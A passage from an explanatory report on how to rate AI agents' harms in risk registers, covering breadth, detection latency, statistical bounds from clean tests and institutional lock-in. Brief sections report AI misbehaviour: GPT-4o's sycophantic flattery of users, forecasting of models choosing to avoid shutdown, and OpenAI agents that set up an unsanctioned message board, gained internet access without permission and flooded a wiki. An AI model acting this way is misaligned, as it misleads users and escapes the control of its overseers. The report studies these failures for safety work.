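Kim and colleagues also simulated how correlation affects third parties. Each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants that a language model ranked highest. With independent rankings, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20% had none. Some of these applicants were presumably poor candidates, but someone whom one model wrongly rejects can't count on the next firm to correct the mistake. When each firm could hire only one person, however, applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better if all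 firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

### Scale and scope in the UN Guiding Principles

The best-developed rules for combining breadth with other criteria come from the field of human rights. The United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011, though they are not legally binding. Under the commentary on Principle 14, the severity of a harm depends on its "scale, scope and irremediable character".

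In this phrase, scale means how grave the harm is and scope means how many people it affects. Software developers often use "scale" for the number of users, so they can easily misread the Principles. Severity is also broader here than in most risk registers, because it includes breadth and irreversibility as well as gravity.

The United Nations guide *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012) explains how to apply the three criteria. A harm can count as severe on any one of them, though grave or widespread harms are often hard to remedy too. Breadth includes people the harm will reach later, as with slow environmental damage. A harm is irremediable to the extent that nobody can return the victims to a situation equivalent to the one they were in before. Compensation makes a harm remediable only to the extent that it restores that situation.

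Principle 24 applies when a company can't address every harm at once. The company should start with the harms that are most severe and those that a delayed response would make impossible to remedy. The guide's example is workers who are unfairly dismissed. If the company waits too long, they may have moved away to find work, and it can no longer easily reinstate them. An agent that wrongly stops someone's welfare payments creates a similar case. The mistake may be easy to correct this week but impossible after the appeal deadline, so it should rank above an equally severe mistake that can wait.

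Severity in this sense is relative to the company's other harms, and once the company has dealt with the worst, it moves on to the next. Likelihood also matters for harms that have not happened yet, but under the guide a company may not give a severe harm lower priority merely because it is unlikely. Under the OECD's February 2026 guidance on due diligence for responsible AI, companies prioritise harms by severity and likelihood.

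Under the Principles, a company must consider risks to people as well as to itself, and consult those who might be affected. For an agent, this would mean consulting job applicants or patients as well as the paying customer. Such consultation is one of the few ways to find third parties whom the designers have overlooked.

A death is severe because of its gravity, and a minor harm to millions of people might be severe because of its breadth. The guide has no rule for deciding which ranks higher.

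### Many small harms against a few grave ones

Suppose a team can fix only one of two faults before release. One will make the agent leave a drug allergy out of a summary, which will kill a patient. The other will make 3 million users each spend ten minutes reformatting. That adds up to about 57 years, more than a patient who dies in middle age would lose, so a team that only adds up lost time will fix the formatting.

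Many people find this absurd. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a well-known explanation in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, a worker at a television station is trapped under equipment and receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for many viewers. Scanlon held that we must be able to justify a choice to each person it affects. The worker can object to waiting far more strongly than any single viewer can object to missing fifteen minutes. No one person suffers the viewers' combined loss, so we don't have to justify that total to anyone.

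The best argument for adding up harms works in small steps. Most people agree that one death is less bad than a million people each losing a leg. They would also agree that a million lost legs are less bad than some much larger number of lost fingers. The steps can continue down to people each losing ten minutes. If each step is right, and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, then ten minutes lost by enough people is worse than one death. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails, and every choice looks arbitrary. Alastair Norcross, who defended adding in *Comparing Harms* (1997), also pointed out that societies permit driving speeds that they know will kill some people, largely for the convenience of everybody else.

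Some philosophers take a middle position, in which the number of people harmed matters only when comparing harms that are roughly as serious as each other. A million people each losing a leg could then outweigh one death, but no number of people each losing a minute could. This fits most people's judgements, but it still needs a cut-off for how similar the harms must be.

Adding up the harms ranks the formatting fault first once there are enough users, while Scanlon's comparison ranks the allergy fault first however many users there are. The middle position also ranks the allergy fault first, but it might rank the formatting fault first if that fault caused 10,000 people to lose their jobs.

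The disagreement is harder to settle for risks. If an agent exposes 2 million people to a one-in-a-million chance of death each, every one of them might reasonably accept the risk to save ten minutes, yet about two would be expected to die. Scanlon's method supports saving the time if we compare the risks people face beforehand, but preventing the deaths if we compare what eventually happens to them.

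A team can often avoid the dispute by checking whether the small harm is actually small. Ten minutes lost every working day is about 40 hours a year for each user, which is no longer trivial. Among 3 million delays, a few will hold up something urgent, such as a hospital referral, and these should have their own entry in the register. If what remains is still trivial for everyone, putting the grave harm first seems right, because the case for adding up losses across people is weakest where the individual losses are smallest. Either way, the register should show the number of people affected and the worst loss to any one of them separately, because a single total would commit the team to adding up losses without anyone having decided to.

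### Concentration in incident data

Two related studies try to rank types of harm from records of past incidents. Both measure how harms are concentrated, and neither counts people.

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, used 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies. Each annotation names a type of harm and a group that suffered it. They put nine groups in order, with artists at the bottom and vulnerable groups, government and the general public at the top. Each type of harm then received a score, which is higher if more of its annotations name groups near the top. If *f*ₖ is the share of annotations that name the group ranked *k* out of *M*, the score works out to

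$$\text{AIH}=\sum_{k=1}^{M} f_k\,\frac{k-\tfrac12}{M}$$

Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harm lowest, at 0.51.

This method uses the order of the groups to represent severity, but that order describes who was harmed rather than how badly. Vei and colleagues call their order illustrative. Swapping a few neighbouring groups hardly changed the ranking of harms, but across all possible orders, the score for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. The formula is a rescaled average of ranks, so it treats every step between groups as equal, although Vei and colleagues say that the score relies only on the order of the groups.

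Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker. The tracker rates each incident from 0 to 5 on ten types of harm, separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm. For each type, they counted the incidents at each rating from 1 to 5 and measured how unevenly the counts were spread. Their methods extend the Lorenz curve and the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, to several dimensions. Environmental harm was the most concentrated and malicious content the least.

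Giudici and colleagues' ranking is almost the opposite of a ranking by severity. One of their two main indices puts the ten types of harm in exactly the reverse order of their average direct ratings. The index is high when most incidents have the same rating, whether that rating is mild or severe. Nearly every incident has a direct environmental rating of 1, but the index would be just as high if nearly every incident had a rating of 5. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not by itself mean more severe harm or more people affected, but they still suggest that it may show which types need closer attention. A team that followed the index alone would start with the types rated mildest. The tracker also has fields for the number of people affected, which would be more useful for rating breadth, but the indices don't use them.

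Like the AI Incident Database, both datasets contain only reported incidents, so they are likely to miss harms that affect many people slightly. A leak that affects a million people and a single wrongful arrest can each be one entry. The low environmental ratings could mean that the damage is small, or that people rarely trace it to a particular AI system. Incident records can help a team notice types of harm missing from its register, but the team will have to estimate the breadth of hidden harms from exposure.

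## Rating detectability and the time before a harm is noticed

The damage from an agent's mistake also depends on how long the mistake continues. Suppose a payroll agent underpays 1,000 employees by $20 each a month. If the payroll office compares the first month's totals with earlier totals, the employees lose a total of $20,000 before somebody spots the error. If nobody checks until the annual audit, the employees lose $240,000.

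A team can find a harm through testing before release, or through monitoring, audits and complaints once the agent is in use. The two stages need separate ratings because a harm can be easy to find at one and hard to find at the other. A test would have shown the PocketOS deletion only under an unlikely combination of conditions, but customers noticed it immediately. By contrast, a program that compares a workbook's formulas before and after an edit finds the overwritten formula in seconds, but a user who looks at the finished sheet sees the right number.

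Before release, a harm's detectability rating is the chance that the planned tests will reveal it. In use, the rating is the detection latency, the time from when the harm begins to when someone able to act on it notices. Both ratings depend on the checks used, so the team has to revise the ratings whenever it adds or drops a check.

### How harm accumulates

If a harm continues at a steady rate *h*, the total is

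$$H = h\,(T_d + T_c)$$

where *T*_d is the detection latency and *T*_c is the time it takes to correct the problem afterwards. With an annual audit and a month for correction, the payroll error costs $20,000 × (12 + 1) = $260,000. A check at the end of the first month would reduce this to $40,000. Correcting the error twice as fast, but still finding it only at the audit, would save just $10,000.

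A new agent rarely causes harm at a steady rate, because more people keep starting to use it. If the number of underpaid employees grows from zero by 1,000 a month, the total underpayment grows with the square of the time, so an error that runs twice as long causes four times the underpayment.

The formula helps little with harms that happen all at once, such as a leaked patient file. Latency can still matter for a single event if the remedy expires. A company that keeps backups for 30 days can restore a deleted file on day 29 but not on day 31, so a latency of more than a month can raise the deletion's irreversibility grade from 2 to 4 or 5.

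### What a clean test rules out

Often the only evidence about a hidden harm before release is that nobody saw it in testing. Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much that proves. If a harm occurs with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

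The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The result is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations, and advised using it for more than 30 cases.

After 10,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If people use the agent 100 million times a day, that rate would mean 30,000 harmful events a day. The true number could also be zero. The team would need 300 million clean tests to bring the upper bound down to one event a day.

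Even this calculation is too optimistic if the tests can miss the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If a test reveals the harm only a fraction *d* of the times it occurs, the upper bound becomes 3/(*dn*). With *d* = 0.1, the same 10,000 clean tests are compatible with up to 300,000 events a day. In the document-editing study by Laban and colleagues, the strongest model lost a large part of the document within twenty edits in some runs, and a test that stopped after two edits would have caught only about a sixth of those runs.

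#### Why upper bounds make a poor ranking

Entering these upper bounds in the register as probabilities can rank a harm that has never been seen above one that has. Suppose a team has tested for one harm 100 times and never seen it, and has seen another harm 50 times in 10,000 tests. The upper bound for the first harm is 3%, while the measured rate of the second is 0.5%. The register would then list the first harm as six times as likely as the second, even though the first may not exist, only because the team tested for it less. Drug regulators have the same difficulty. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three can make a side effect that never appeared in trials look more frequent than it is.

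*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding up the bounds makes the distortion worse. If none of ten harms appeared in the same 10,000 tests, the ten separate bounds add up to 30 in 10,000. But the bound for the ten harms treated as one group is only 3 in 10,000, because that group also had no cases in 10,000 tests.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend starting with an estimate based on what people already know about an event, then updating it with the test results. They advise being "candid" rather than "conservative" because cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in a later decision. A register that follows this advice would rank harms by the best estimate and list the upper bound next to it. When tests are few, however, the ranking will depend mostly on the starting estimate,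 and two careful people may start from very different ones.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in tests

Recording only whether each test failed loses information, because a request that got a safe answer when tested might get a harmful one once in a thousand attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these small probabilities to predict failures that had not yet occurred.

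They estimated how likely each test request was to produce a given behaviour, either by asking the model for many answers or by calculating the probability of one particular answer directly. They called this the elicitation probability. Much of the danger in wide use comes from the few requests with the highest values, and a larger number of requests will include worse ones. To predict how much worse, they converted each probability *p* into a score:

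$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Under extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the harm, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 100 chance. These are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², so the exponent has halved. If the pattern continues, the exponent halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. The riskiest request in 10,000 would then cause the harm 1 time in 10, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 time in 3. A team that had tried each of its 1,000 requests once would probably not have seen the harm.

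Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method's forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they falsely reassure the developer.

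The improvement was smaller for misaligned actions, such as a model choosing to avoid being shut down. Jones and colleagues gave a model different standing instructions, as a company would when adapting it to sales or medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions. When no instruction in the test set made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecast of that answer's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

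They checked jumps of up to a factor of 1,000, but going from 10,000 tests to 100 million daily uses is a factor of 10,000. They think the line can be extended that far, but checking would have been too expensive. They also assumed that people will send the same kinds of request after release as in the test set, but attackers change their requests when old ones stop working.

For hidden harms, the method is also limited to behaviours that someone can name beforehand and recognise in a single answer. Someone could do this for an overwritten formula, but not for a student who learns slightly less because an agent drafted the essay. The method therefore helps with harms that are hidden because they are rare, but very little with those that are slow or thinly spread.

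### Failures that stay hidden until something else fails

Reliability engineers have long worked with a different kind of hidden problem, in which a protective device breaks and nobody notices because nobody needs it yet. A company's backup system may stop saving files in March, and the company may not find out until November, when an agent deletes a database.

If the device fails at a rate of λ a year and the company tests it every τ years, a failure is about equally likely at any point between two tests. On average, it therefore stays hidden for half the interval. The average share of time for which the device doesn't work is

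$$\frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau}\lambda t\,dt = \frac{\lambda\tau}{2}$$

as long as λτ is small. A backup that fails once in ten years, with yearly tests, is out of action 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 5% of the time. With monthly tests, the figure is about 0.4%.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, add the repair time *T*_c, which gives λ(τ/2 + *T*_c). This is the accumulated-harm formula with half the test interval as the detection latency. Their example is a safety valve in an undersea well that fails 8 times per million hours. If the valve is tested every six months and takes a month to repair, it is broken without anyone knowing for about 1.8% of the time, and broken and waiting for repair for another 0.6%.

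*Partial Proof Testing Example*, a guidance example from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, restricts the half-interval formula to devices that people need about once a year or less. That would include many companies' backups but not a filter that checks every action an agent takes, because such a filter can let harm through within minutes of breaking.

The formula also holds only if each test reveals every hidden failure. *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes such assumptions as unrealistic but sometimes close enough. Suppose the yearly test confirms that the backup file exists but never tries to restore it. If the test finds 80% of failures, and the rest stay hidden until the company replaces the system after ten years, the backup is unusable about 13% of the time instead of 5%.

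A second backup helps a great deal if the two fail independently, because both would then be broken at once only about 0.3% of the time. If 10% of failures affect both, for example because one expired password stops them together, the figure rises to about 0.8%, mostly because of the shared failures. In the PocketOS case, the agent could reach the database and all its backups, so having several copies didn't help.

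#### The aviation rule

Aviation regulators call these latent failures. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration, applies to new designs of large aircraft. The agency wrote it after accidents and incidents caused partly by weak design standards for such failures. Under the earlier rules, the agency could certify an aircraft in which an undetected failure plus one more failure would cause a crash.

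A latent failure is significant if it would be hazardous or catastrophic in combination with one or more other failures or events. Manufacturers must eliminate such failures as far as is practical, and otherwise keep the time they stay hidden as short as possible. (They are exempt if the system would meet the ordinary safety limits even with the failure already present.) The rule is stricter where two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must then show that:

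- further protection against failure is impractical;
- once one latent failure has happened, the remaining risk of catastrophe is "remote", which means that nobody expects it in the life of any one aircraft;
- the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with each active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

Where the design depends on inspections to find hidden failures in time, those inspections become mandatory for the airline.

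An AI developer could apply the same reasoning to an agent with permission to delete a production database. The wrong deletion is the active failure, and a broken backup is the latent one. To keep the chance of a broken backup at 1 in 1,000, a company whose backup fails once in ten years would have to test it about every week. These tests take little effort, though nobody requires them of office software and most deletions are far less serious than a plane crash. The aviation rule limits how likely a failure is to be present but undetected, whereas the usual register only scores detectability and lets the team accept any value.

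### How long harms have gone unnoticed

Few organisations publish the dates needed to measure detection latency, and the best records come from medicine. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them (32%) had needed a new safety measure, usually a prominent warning or a notice to doctors. Only three drugs had left the market for safety reasons. The median time from approval to the first safety measure was 4.2 years.

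The main trials before approval are usually too small and too short to find rare or delayed side effects. According to MDedge, most have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. A side effect that affects 1 patient in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing among 1,000 patients, and one that takes a year to develop will not appear in a six-month trial, however common it is.

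*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports a different figure, a median of 2.2 years, for cancer drugs that reached the market early on limited evidence. Some problems take much longer. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries, cites an estimate that a drug has a 20% chance of receiving a new top-level warning or leaving the market within 25 years.

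These figures are imperfect measures of latency. They cover the time until the regulator acts, which can be long after the first doctor becomes suspicious. But they include only problems that somebody eventually found, so a team that uses them in its register will leave out the best-hidden harms.

With asbestos, the disease itself caused the delay. Mesothelioma, the cancer most closely linked to asbestos, usually appears decades after a worker first breathes in the fibres. By the time doctors see the first cases, many more people have already inhaled enough to become ill, and ending the exposure then does not help them. For harms of this kind, *h* in the formula must be the rate at which people are exposed to future harm, because the number of visible cases is far too low at first. An agent that slowly replaces a firm's bookkeepers could cause the same type of damage, because the firm may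 notice the lost skills only when it needs them.

#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI noticed one well-documented AI harm within days. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The sycophantic new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

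OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the release was complete on Friday, April 25, and that by Sunday the company could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem. On Monday it started to restore the earlier version, which took about a day. Detection therefore took about three days, and full correction took about two more.

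OpenAI's tests before release did not detect the update's sycophancy. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off.

User approval was a poor test for this fault because people often like being flattered, and that preference hid the fault in the trial. The same preference probably helped to cause the fault, since OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training and believes they probably made the model more agreeable.

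The change was also easier to see because it was sudden. If it had come in ten small steps over a year, users could not have compared it with an earlier version still fresh in their minds, and the company might have taken far longer to notice.

#### Slower cases

Anthropic took longer to find three bugs that made its Claude models' answers worse, which it describes in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The first began on August 5, 2025, when Anthropic's systems started sending about 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. Some users complained in early August, but the company couldn't tell these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation in late August, after a routine change had begun to make the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of that model's requests went to the wrong servers. Engineers released a fix on September 4 and finished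 installing it everywhere on September 18. The company took more than three weeks to detect the problem and about three more to correct it.

The company's evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Engineers also had trouble finding examples because the privacy rules that protect users limited which conversations they could read. A team that plans to rely on reading conversations should check beforehand whether it will be allowed to.

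Another of the three bugs was a latent failure. A fault in the software that prepares Claude for one type of chip could make the model skip its most likely next word. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related problem, which happened to hide this fault too. In August 2025, they fixed what they thought was the root cause and removed the workaround, and the fault began to affect users.

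Sometimes people notice a problem but the information doesn't reach anyone who can act on it. In 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations set up their own message board and gained access to the internet without permission. OpenAI later said that an internal team saw signs of both in late May, but that the leaders who responded to an incident on July 5 did not know that the board existed. The delay from the first sighting was more than five weeks. The register should therefore state who has to notice a harm and how.

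In September 2026, outside researchers made another episode public. They had found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an old German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, so anyone watching it would have seen the change at once. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. A developer can notice a harm long before anyone else does, and the people harmed may need to know about it to protect themselves.

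AI systems can shorten the delay by reading far more records than people can. OpenAI has used models to search old conversations for points where the user's mood got worse, then judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Conversations with such points were about twice as likely to contain breaches of its rules for model behaviour. This method can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but only if they upset the user. It would probably have missed much of the flattery in April 2025, and it cannot find harm to people outside the conversation.

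### Ranking a harm higher or measuring it first

Harms that are hard to detect have longer to accumulate before anyone notices them, which is a reason to rank them near the top. But there is also little evidence that they exist, which weakens the case for ranking them highly. Failure mode and effects analysis gives a worse score to failures that are harder to detect, while some AI developers track a risk only if they can measure it.

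The formula supports ranking such harms higher. A harm that certainly exists and does 10 units of damage a month for two months does 20 units in total. A suspected harm might do the same monthly damage for 25 months. If it has a 20% chance of being real, its expected damage is 0.2 × 10 × 25 = 50 units. It should rank below the certain harm only if the team thinks the chance is below 8%.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o supports this view. The company released an update that had good test results, even though a few testers were uneasy about it. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking releases on qualitative signals even when the quantitative results are good. One case is weak evidence, however, and OpenAI has not published how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine.

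Those who would measure first can reply that the 20% is a guess. People can imagine far more undetectable harms than a team could prevent, and if each one ranks high because no test can rule it out, the register will fill with them. Protections against harms that don't exist still cost money and make the agent less useful. Measurement is useful whether or not the harm is real, since it either removes the entry or shortens the detection latency.

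The team can resolve part of the disagreement by asking how likely its tests were to reveal a real harm. Suppose it starts with a 20% suspicion that a harm exists, and a test comes back clean. If the test would have revealed a real harm 90% of the time, the suspicion should fall to about 2%. If it would have revealed one only 10% of the time, the suspicion should fall only to about 18%. A clean result from a poor test is therefore no reason to move an entry up or down the list.

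The rest depends on costs. Suppose that preventing the suspected harm costs 30, whether the team does it now or after finding the problem. A measurement that would reveal the harm within three months costs 5, and correction takes one month. The expected totals, including the chance of having to pay for the correction later, are:

| | Base case | Harm ten times as large | Measurement misses the harm half the time |
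|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 56 | 506 | 56 |
| Prevent now | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Measure first | 19 | 91 | 40 |

In the base case, measuring first is the best choice unless the harm is large enough to do serious damage in four months or the measurement is unreliable. It is also not the best choice for irreversible harms, because the team can't undo the damage done while it measures. If the team can measure before release, no damage accumulates in the meantime, and the main drawback is the delay.

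The suspected harm has a high priority in all three columns, since doing nothing is the worst choice in each. The columns differ in whether the team spends its money on prevention or on measurement. For the overwritten formula, measurement is clearly right, because a program that compares formulas costs little and works on the first day. For the loss of bookkeeping skills, a reliable measurement might take years. The team would then have to judge from the mechanism and from similar cases in other trades whether to act without one, for example by having people continue to do some of the accounts.

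## Rating lock-in of institutions and values

A firm that has lost its bookkeepers can hire new ones as long as other people still learn the trade. But if most firms hand their accounts to AI agents, fewer students will choose bookkeeping, colleges will close their courses, and software companies will stop building accounting programs for people to use. Each firm that switches makes it a little harder for the others to switch back.

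This feedback distinguishes lock-in from a one-off irreversible loss. Nobody can take back a leaked medical file, but the loss is complete on the first day and does not make anything else harder to change. Lock-in may be easy to reverse on the first day and become harder to reverse each year. An entry can therefore deserve a high lock-in rating while its irreversibility grade is still 1 or 2, though a team that rates both must avoid counting the same damage twice.

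Some writers define lock-in by its result instead. A definition in *What is lock-in?* counts a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. That definition also covers the leaked file, and it doesn't tell designers what to look for. With the definition by mechanism, they can check the design for what becomes harder to change as more people use the agent.

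### Arthur's model of increasing returns

The economist Brian Arthur built the standard model of this feedback. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined two technologies, A and B, that become more useful as more people adopt them. There are two types of customer. If *n*_A and *n*_B customers have already chosen A and B, a customer of type R values them at

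$$a_R + r\,n_A \quad\text{and}\quad b_R + r\,n_B$$

where *a*_R is larger than *b*_R, so type R prefers A at the start. Type S has its own figures and prefers B. Customers arrive in random order, and each picks whatever is worth more to it at that moment. A customer of type R gives up its own preference once B's lead in customers is larger than (*a*_R − *b*_R)/*r*.

Suppose small and large firms choose between two payroll agents, A and B. Small firms value A at 10 and B at 7.5, while large firms value A at 7.5 and B at 10. Each earlier customer of an agent adds 1 to its value because more accountants know the product.

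| Firm | Type | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | 10 | 7.5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | Large | 8.5 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | Small | 11 | 8.5 | A | 1 |
| 4 | Small | 12 | 8.5 | A | 2 |
| 5 | Large | 10.5 | 11 | B | 1 |
| 6 | Small | 13 | 9.5 | A | 2 |
| 7 | Small | 14 | 9.5 | A | 3 |
| 8 | Large | 12.5 | 12 | A | 4 |

The eighth firm prefers B by 2.5, but A's lead of three outweighs that preference, so it chooses A, as does every later firm of either type. A discount of just over 0.5 on B would have led the eighth firm to choose B. For a large firm that came 108th, the discount would have to be more than 100.

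If the first three firms had all been large, B would have won. An observer who knows every firm's preferences can predict that one product will take the market, but not which one. When both types of firm are equally common, and A locks in at a lead of *U* and B at a lead of *L*, the chance that A wins is *L*/(*L* + *U*). Here both leads are three, so A's chance is one half, and lock-in takes nine firms on average. If large firms liked B so much that A needed a lead of six, A's chance would fall to one third.

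Two of Arthur's critics discuss his example of how the better product can lose. Product A is worth 10 to its first adopter and product B only 4, but B improves faster and is the better choice for everyone if more than 30 people adopt it. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and B never gets enough adopters to become the better choice.

Arthur also describes a case in which both products survive. If the gains from extra customers run out, a lead may never grow large enough to override people's own preferences. A designer should therefore ask whether and when those gains run out. A payroll agent may gain little from its thousandth customer, while a file format that firms use to exchange records keeps getting more useful until everybody has it.

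### The dispute over real cases

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the layout to an 1873 typewriter whose type bars jammed when a typist struck certain keys in quick succession. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs without the jamming problem were appearing, but by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

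David gave three causes for QWERTY's lock-in. First, typists' skills had to match the machines' layout. Second, each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and each new machine made the skill more useful to typists. Third, retraining typists was expensive, whereas manufacturers could rearrange the keys cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists. David called the result "the wrong system" and cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days.

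Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, re-examined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Other ergonomic studies have put Dvorak's speed advantage at about 2% to 6%, which is small compared with the effort of retraining. Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, argues that the layout suited its machine very well. He counted how often consecutive letters in *A Tale of Two Cities* would have used neighbouring type bars on an 1896 Remington, and found 158 cases with QWERTY and 5,099 with Dvorak. This is good evidence that the design was no accident, but little evidence about whether people would be better off with another layout on modern keyboards, which have no type bars to jam.

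Video recorders are a clearer case against lock-in, because an early lead did not protect Sony's Betamax from a rival that was better at something buyers cared about. Betamax had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. VHS recorders arrived in 1977 with a longer playing time, and within months they were outselling Betamax.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that damaging lock-in requires unusual conditions. Someone must know that another option is better, since otherwise the mistake was not avoidable, but no one can have found a way to profit from that knowledge. In Arthur's example, the owner of the better technology, B, could pay early adopters to join and recover the money later. They calculate that with 100 eventual adopters, B's owner could spend up to 2,090 on this, while A's owner could spend only 1,450.

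This remedy works for products that have owners, but nobody owns the training of bookkeepers or a society's habits of argument, so nobody can pay the early adopters of a better alternative and recover the money later. Liebowitz and Margolis also don't call a choice inefficient if people regret it later but could not have known better at the time. Most hidden harms come from such choices. A designer can still reduce these harms by keeping the choices easy to change as people learn more.

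The economists' dispute suggests that a register needs two figures for lock-in, one for how hard the state is to leave and one for how much worse it is than what people would otherwise have. The second is often harder to estimate. In a later reply to critics, David himself wrote that measuring the economic importance of such a path raises difficult questions about what would have happened instead.

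### Persistence from the yearly chance of exit

One measure of how hard a state is to leave is the chance that people leave it in a given year. If that chance is a constant *q*, the probability that the state still holds after *t* years is (1 − *q*)ᵗ, and its expected duration is 1/*q* years, or 100 years when *q* is 1%.

| Rating | Yearly chance of exit | Expected duration | Chance it still holds after 10 years |
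|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 years | 0.1% |
| 2 | 20% | 5 years | 11% |
| 3 | 5% | 20 years | 60% |
| 4 | 1% | 100 years | 90% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 99% |

A locked-in state with a 1% chance of ending each year lasts 100 years on average, but it has a 50% chance of ending within 69 years.

Under lock-in, the chance of leaving a state falls over time, whereas a state that merely lasts has a constant chance of exit. This decline matters more than the starting value. Suppose the chance is 20% in the first year and halves every year after that. There is then about a 65% chance that people never leave the state, but a team that looked only at the first year would expect it to last five years. To rate such an entry, the team should estimate the chance for the first year and for, say, the fifth, and use the fifth-year figure if the two differ much.

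To support these estimates, a team can examine what leaving would involve. For the payroll agent, the team could check how many customers have exported their records to another product in the past year, how long it took, and whether that time is increasing. AI may also make some states easier to leave. For example, an agent that can translate one company's file format into another's in an afternoon would remove part of David's third cause.

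### Significance, persistence and contingency

Duration alone does not show how much a locked-in state matters. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The significance, persistence, contingency framework*, split the change in value that an event causes into three factors:

$$\Delta V = \text{Significance} \times \text{Persistence} \times \text{Contingency}$$

Significance is the average change in value per year while a state of affairs lasts, and persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is the share of that time for which the state would not have existed without the event that caused it. *Visualizations of the significance persistence contingency* illustrates persistence by comparing a city that pays for snow sculptures with one that pays for stone sculptures, which are less pretty but last longer.

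Suppose a team is comparing two harms (the figures are invented). Its payroll agent stores records in a format that no other software can read. The harm to customers is 10 units a year and will last 20 years, but a rival's product would have caused the same harm four years later. Contingency is therefore 4/20 = 0.2. The team also makes an agent that marks school essays and rewards one style of argument, and exam boards are copying its criteria into their own rules. The harm is 3 units a year and will last 50 years, but it would have occurred in 20 of those years anyway.

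- Record format: 10 × 20 × 0.2 = 40
- Essay criteria: 3 × 50 × 0.6 = 90

The essay criteria rank higher, although they cause less than a third as much damage each year. Multiplying is valid here because the inputs are units of harm, years and shares, not ordinal ratings.

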